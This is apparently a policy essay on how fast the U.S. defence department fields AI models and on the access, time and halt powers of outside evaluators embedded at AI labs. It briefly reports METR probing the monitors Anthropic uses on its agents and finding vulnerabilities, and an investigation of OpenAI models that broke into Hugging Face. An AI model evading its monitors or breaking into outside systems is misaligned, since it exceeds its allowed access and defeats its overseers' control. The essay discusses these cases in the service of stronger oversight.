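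The target limits how long the department and its suppliers have to test and install a model after its developer releases it to the public. It doesn't require the developer to launch on any particular date. If the department waited for the release and then tested for 20 business days, it would have two days left to discuss the results, fix problems and install the model. To do much more, it would need a copy before release, so it has good reason to negotiate early access.

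Such speed would be a big change. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Soldiers and analysts who wait that long miss improvements, including better resistance to attacks. Some of the delay probably came from slow approvals that added little safety.

The memo treats testing as part of this problem. It tells officials to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, contracting, "test and evaluation and certification", and other items. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the tests are among the obstacles, although the literal instruction is to remove obstacles to testing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said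 that barriers in these areas were "now treated as operational risks".

A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including tests required only by the department's own policy. The memo doesn't require waivers to expire, the board to record the risk, or the people responsible for testing to agree. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists approvals to operate software on government networks among the areas where the department wants to remove blockers.

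The memo calls for monthly figures on how quickly the main projects deploy AI, and for measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not for a count of unfinished tests or open defects. NASA's monthly briefings before the loss of Columbia had a similar gap.

The memo says the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may be true of a tool that drafts emails, because the user can read the draft and correct it. But the strategy also covers AI for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. The 30-day target applies to both uses. It would be safer to let office tools meet it after short tests and give weapons-related systems a separate deadline counted from the end of their testing.

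The department doesn't appear to have published how often it meets the target or how many tests the board has waived. Since the target is a criterion for choosing suppliers, officials could treat it as one consideration among several, and it may matter less in practice than the memo suggests.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to giving embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is weaker than a commitment.

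These evaluators' ability to protect a launch decision depends on how much time they get, what they can see, and whether they can delay the launch.

In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, and said some would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of the company's systems.

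METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The volume of material forced them to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site evidently doesn't guarantee investigators enough access or time.

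Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators should see what a company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and the company should explain any refusal to share information. The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing.

Continuous access would help most with time, because much of the work can happen during training without delaying a release. If 15 of 20 days' work is finished by the end of training, a two-week window is long enough for the rest. However, the proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally and leaves out tests of the final model before release, so companies would still have to arrange those.

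Close access also has drawbacks. Evaluators may see trade secrets, the company may fear that a written finding will later appear in court, and its staff have to spend time answering questions. Evaluators who work beside the same employees for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. Quarterly reports and regular rotation of evaluators could reduce this risk, but new evaluators would know less about the company's systems.

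None of the arrangements gives evaluators the right to halt a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious concerns to a senior safety manager, then to the board or another oversight body, and to the government if the company still doesn't act. In other industries, on-site inspectors can have more power. American meat companies, for example, can't sell meat without the government's mark of inspection, and inspectors can withhold it.

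The White House accord of 29 September is less detailed and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and the companies agreed to police themselves. Journalists have reported no minimum testing time or level of access, so each auditor may get only the time and access its contract provides. Even if a contract gave the auditor a right to halt, the accord couldn't stop the company from ending the contract.

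The auditor could still be useful if it reported to the board committee instead of the executives who promised a launch date. The committee could itself then delay the launch. Its members would need to receive the findings in time to act on them, and to keep their seats if they refused to approve the launch.

There are good reasons not to give a private evaluator an unlimited veto. Evaluators make mistakes, nobody elected them, and a developer might choose the most lenient one. But taking a concern to the government may not achieve much. None of the American state laws in the table lets an authority stop a launch, so an official could only ask the company to wait, as the government did with GPT-5.6.

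A short hold would be easier to defend. A law could let an approved evaluator delay a launch once, for up to ten business days, if the evaluator published its reasons. Only a public authority could order a longer delay. The rule would need to apply to all competing developers, so that none lost customers by accepting a hold. The full hold would have given Apollo 24 calendar days instead of ten between its second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and the launch.
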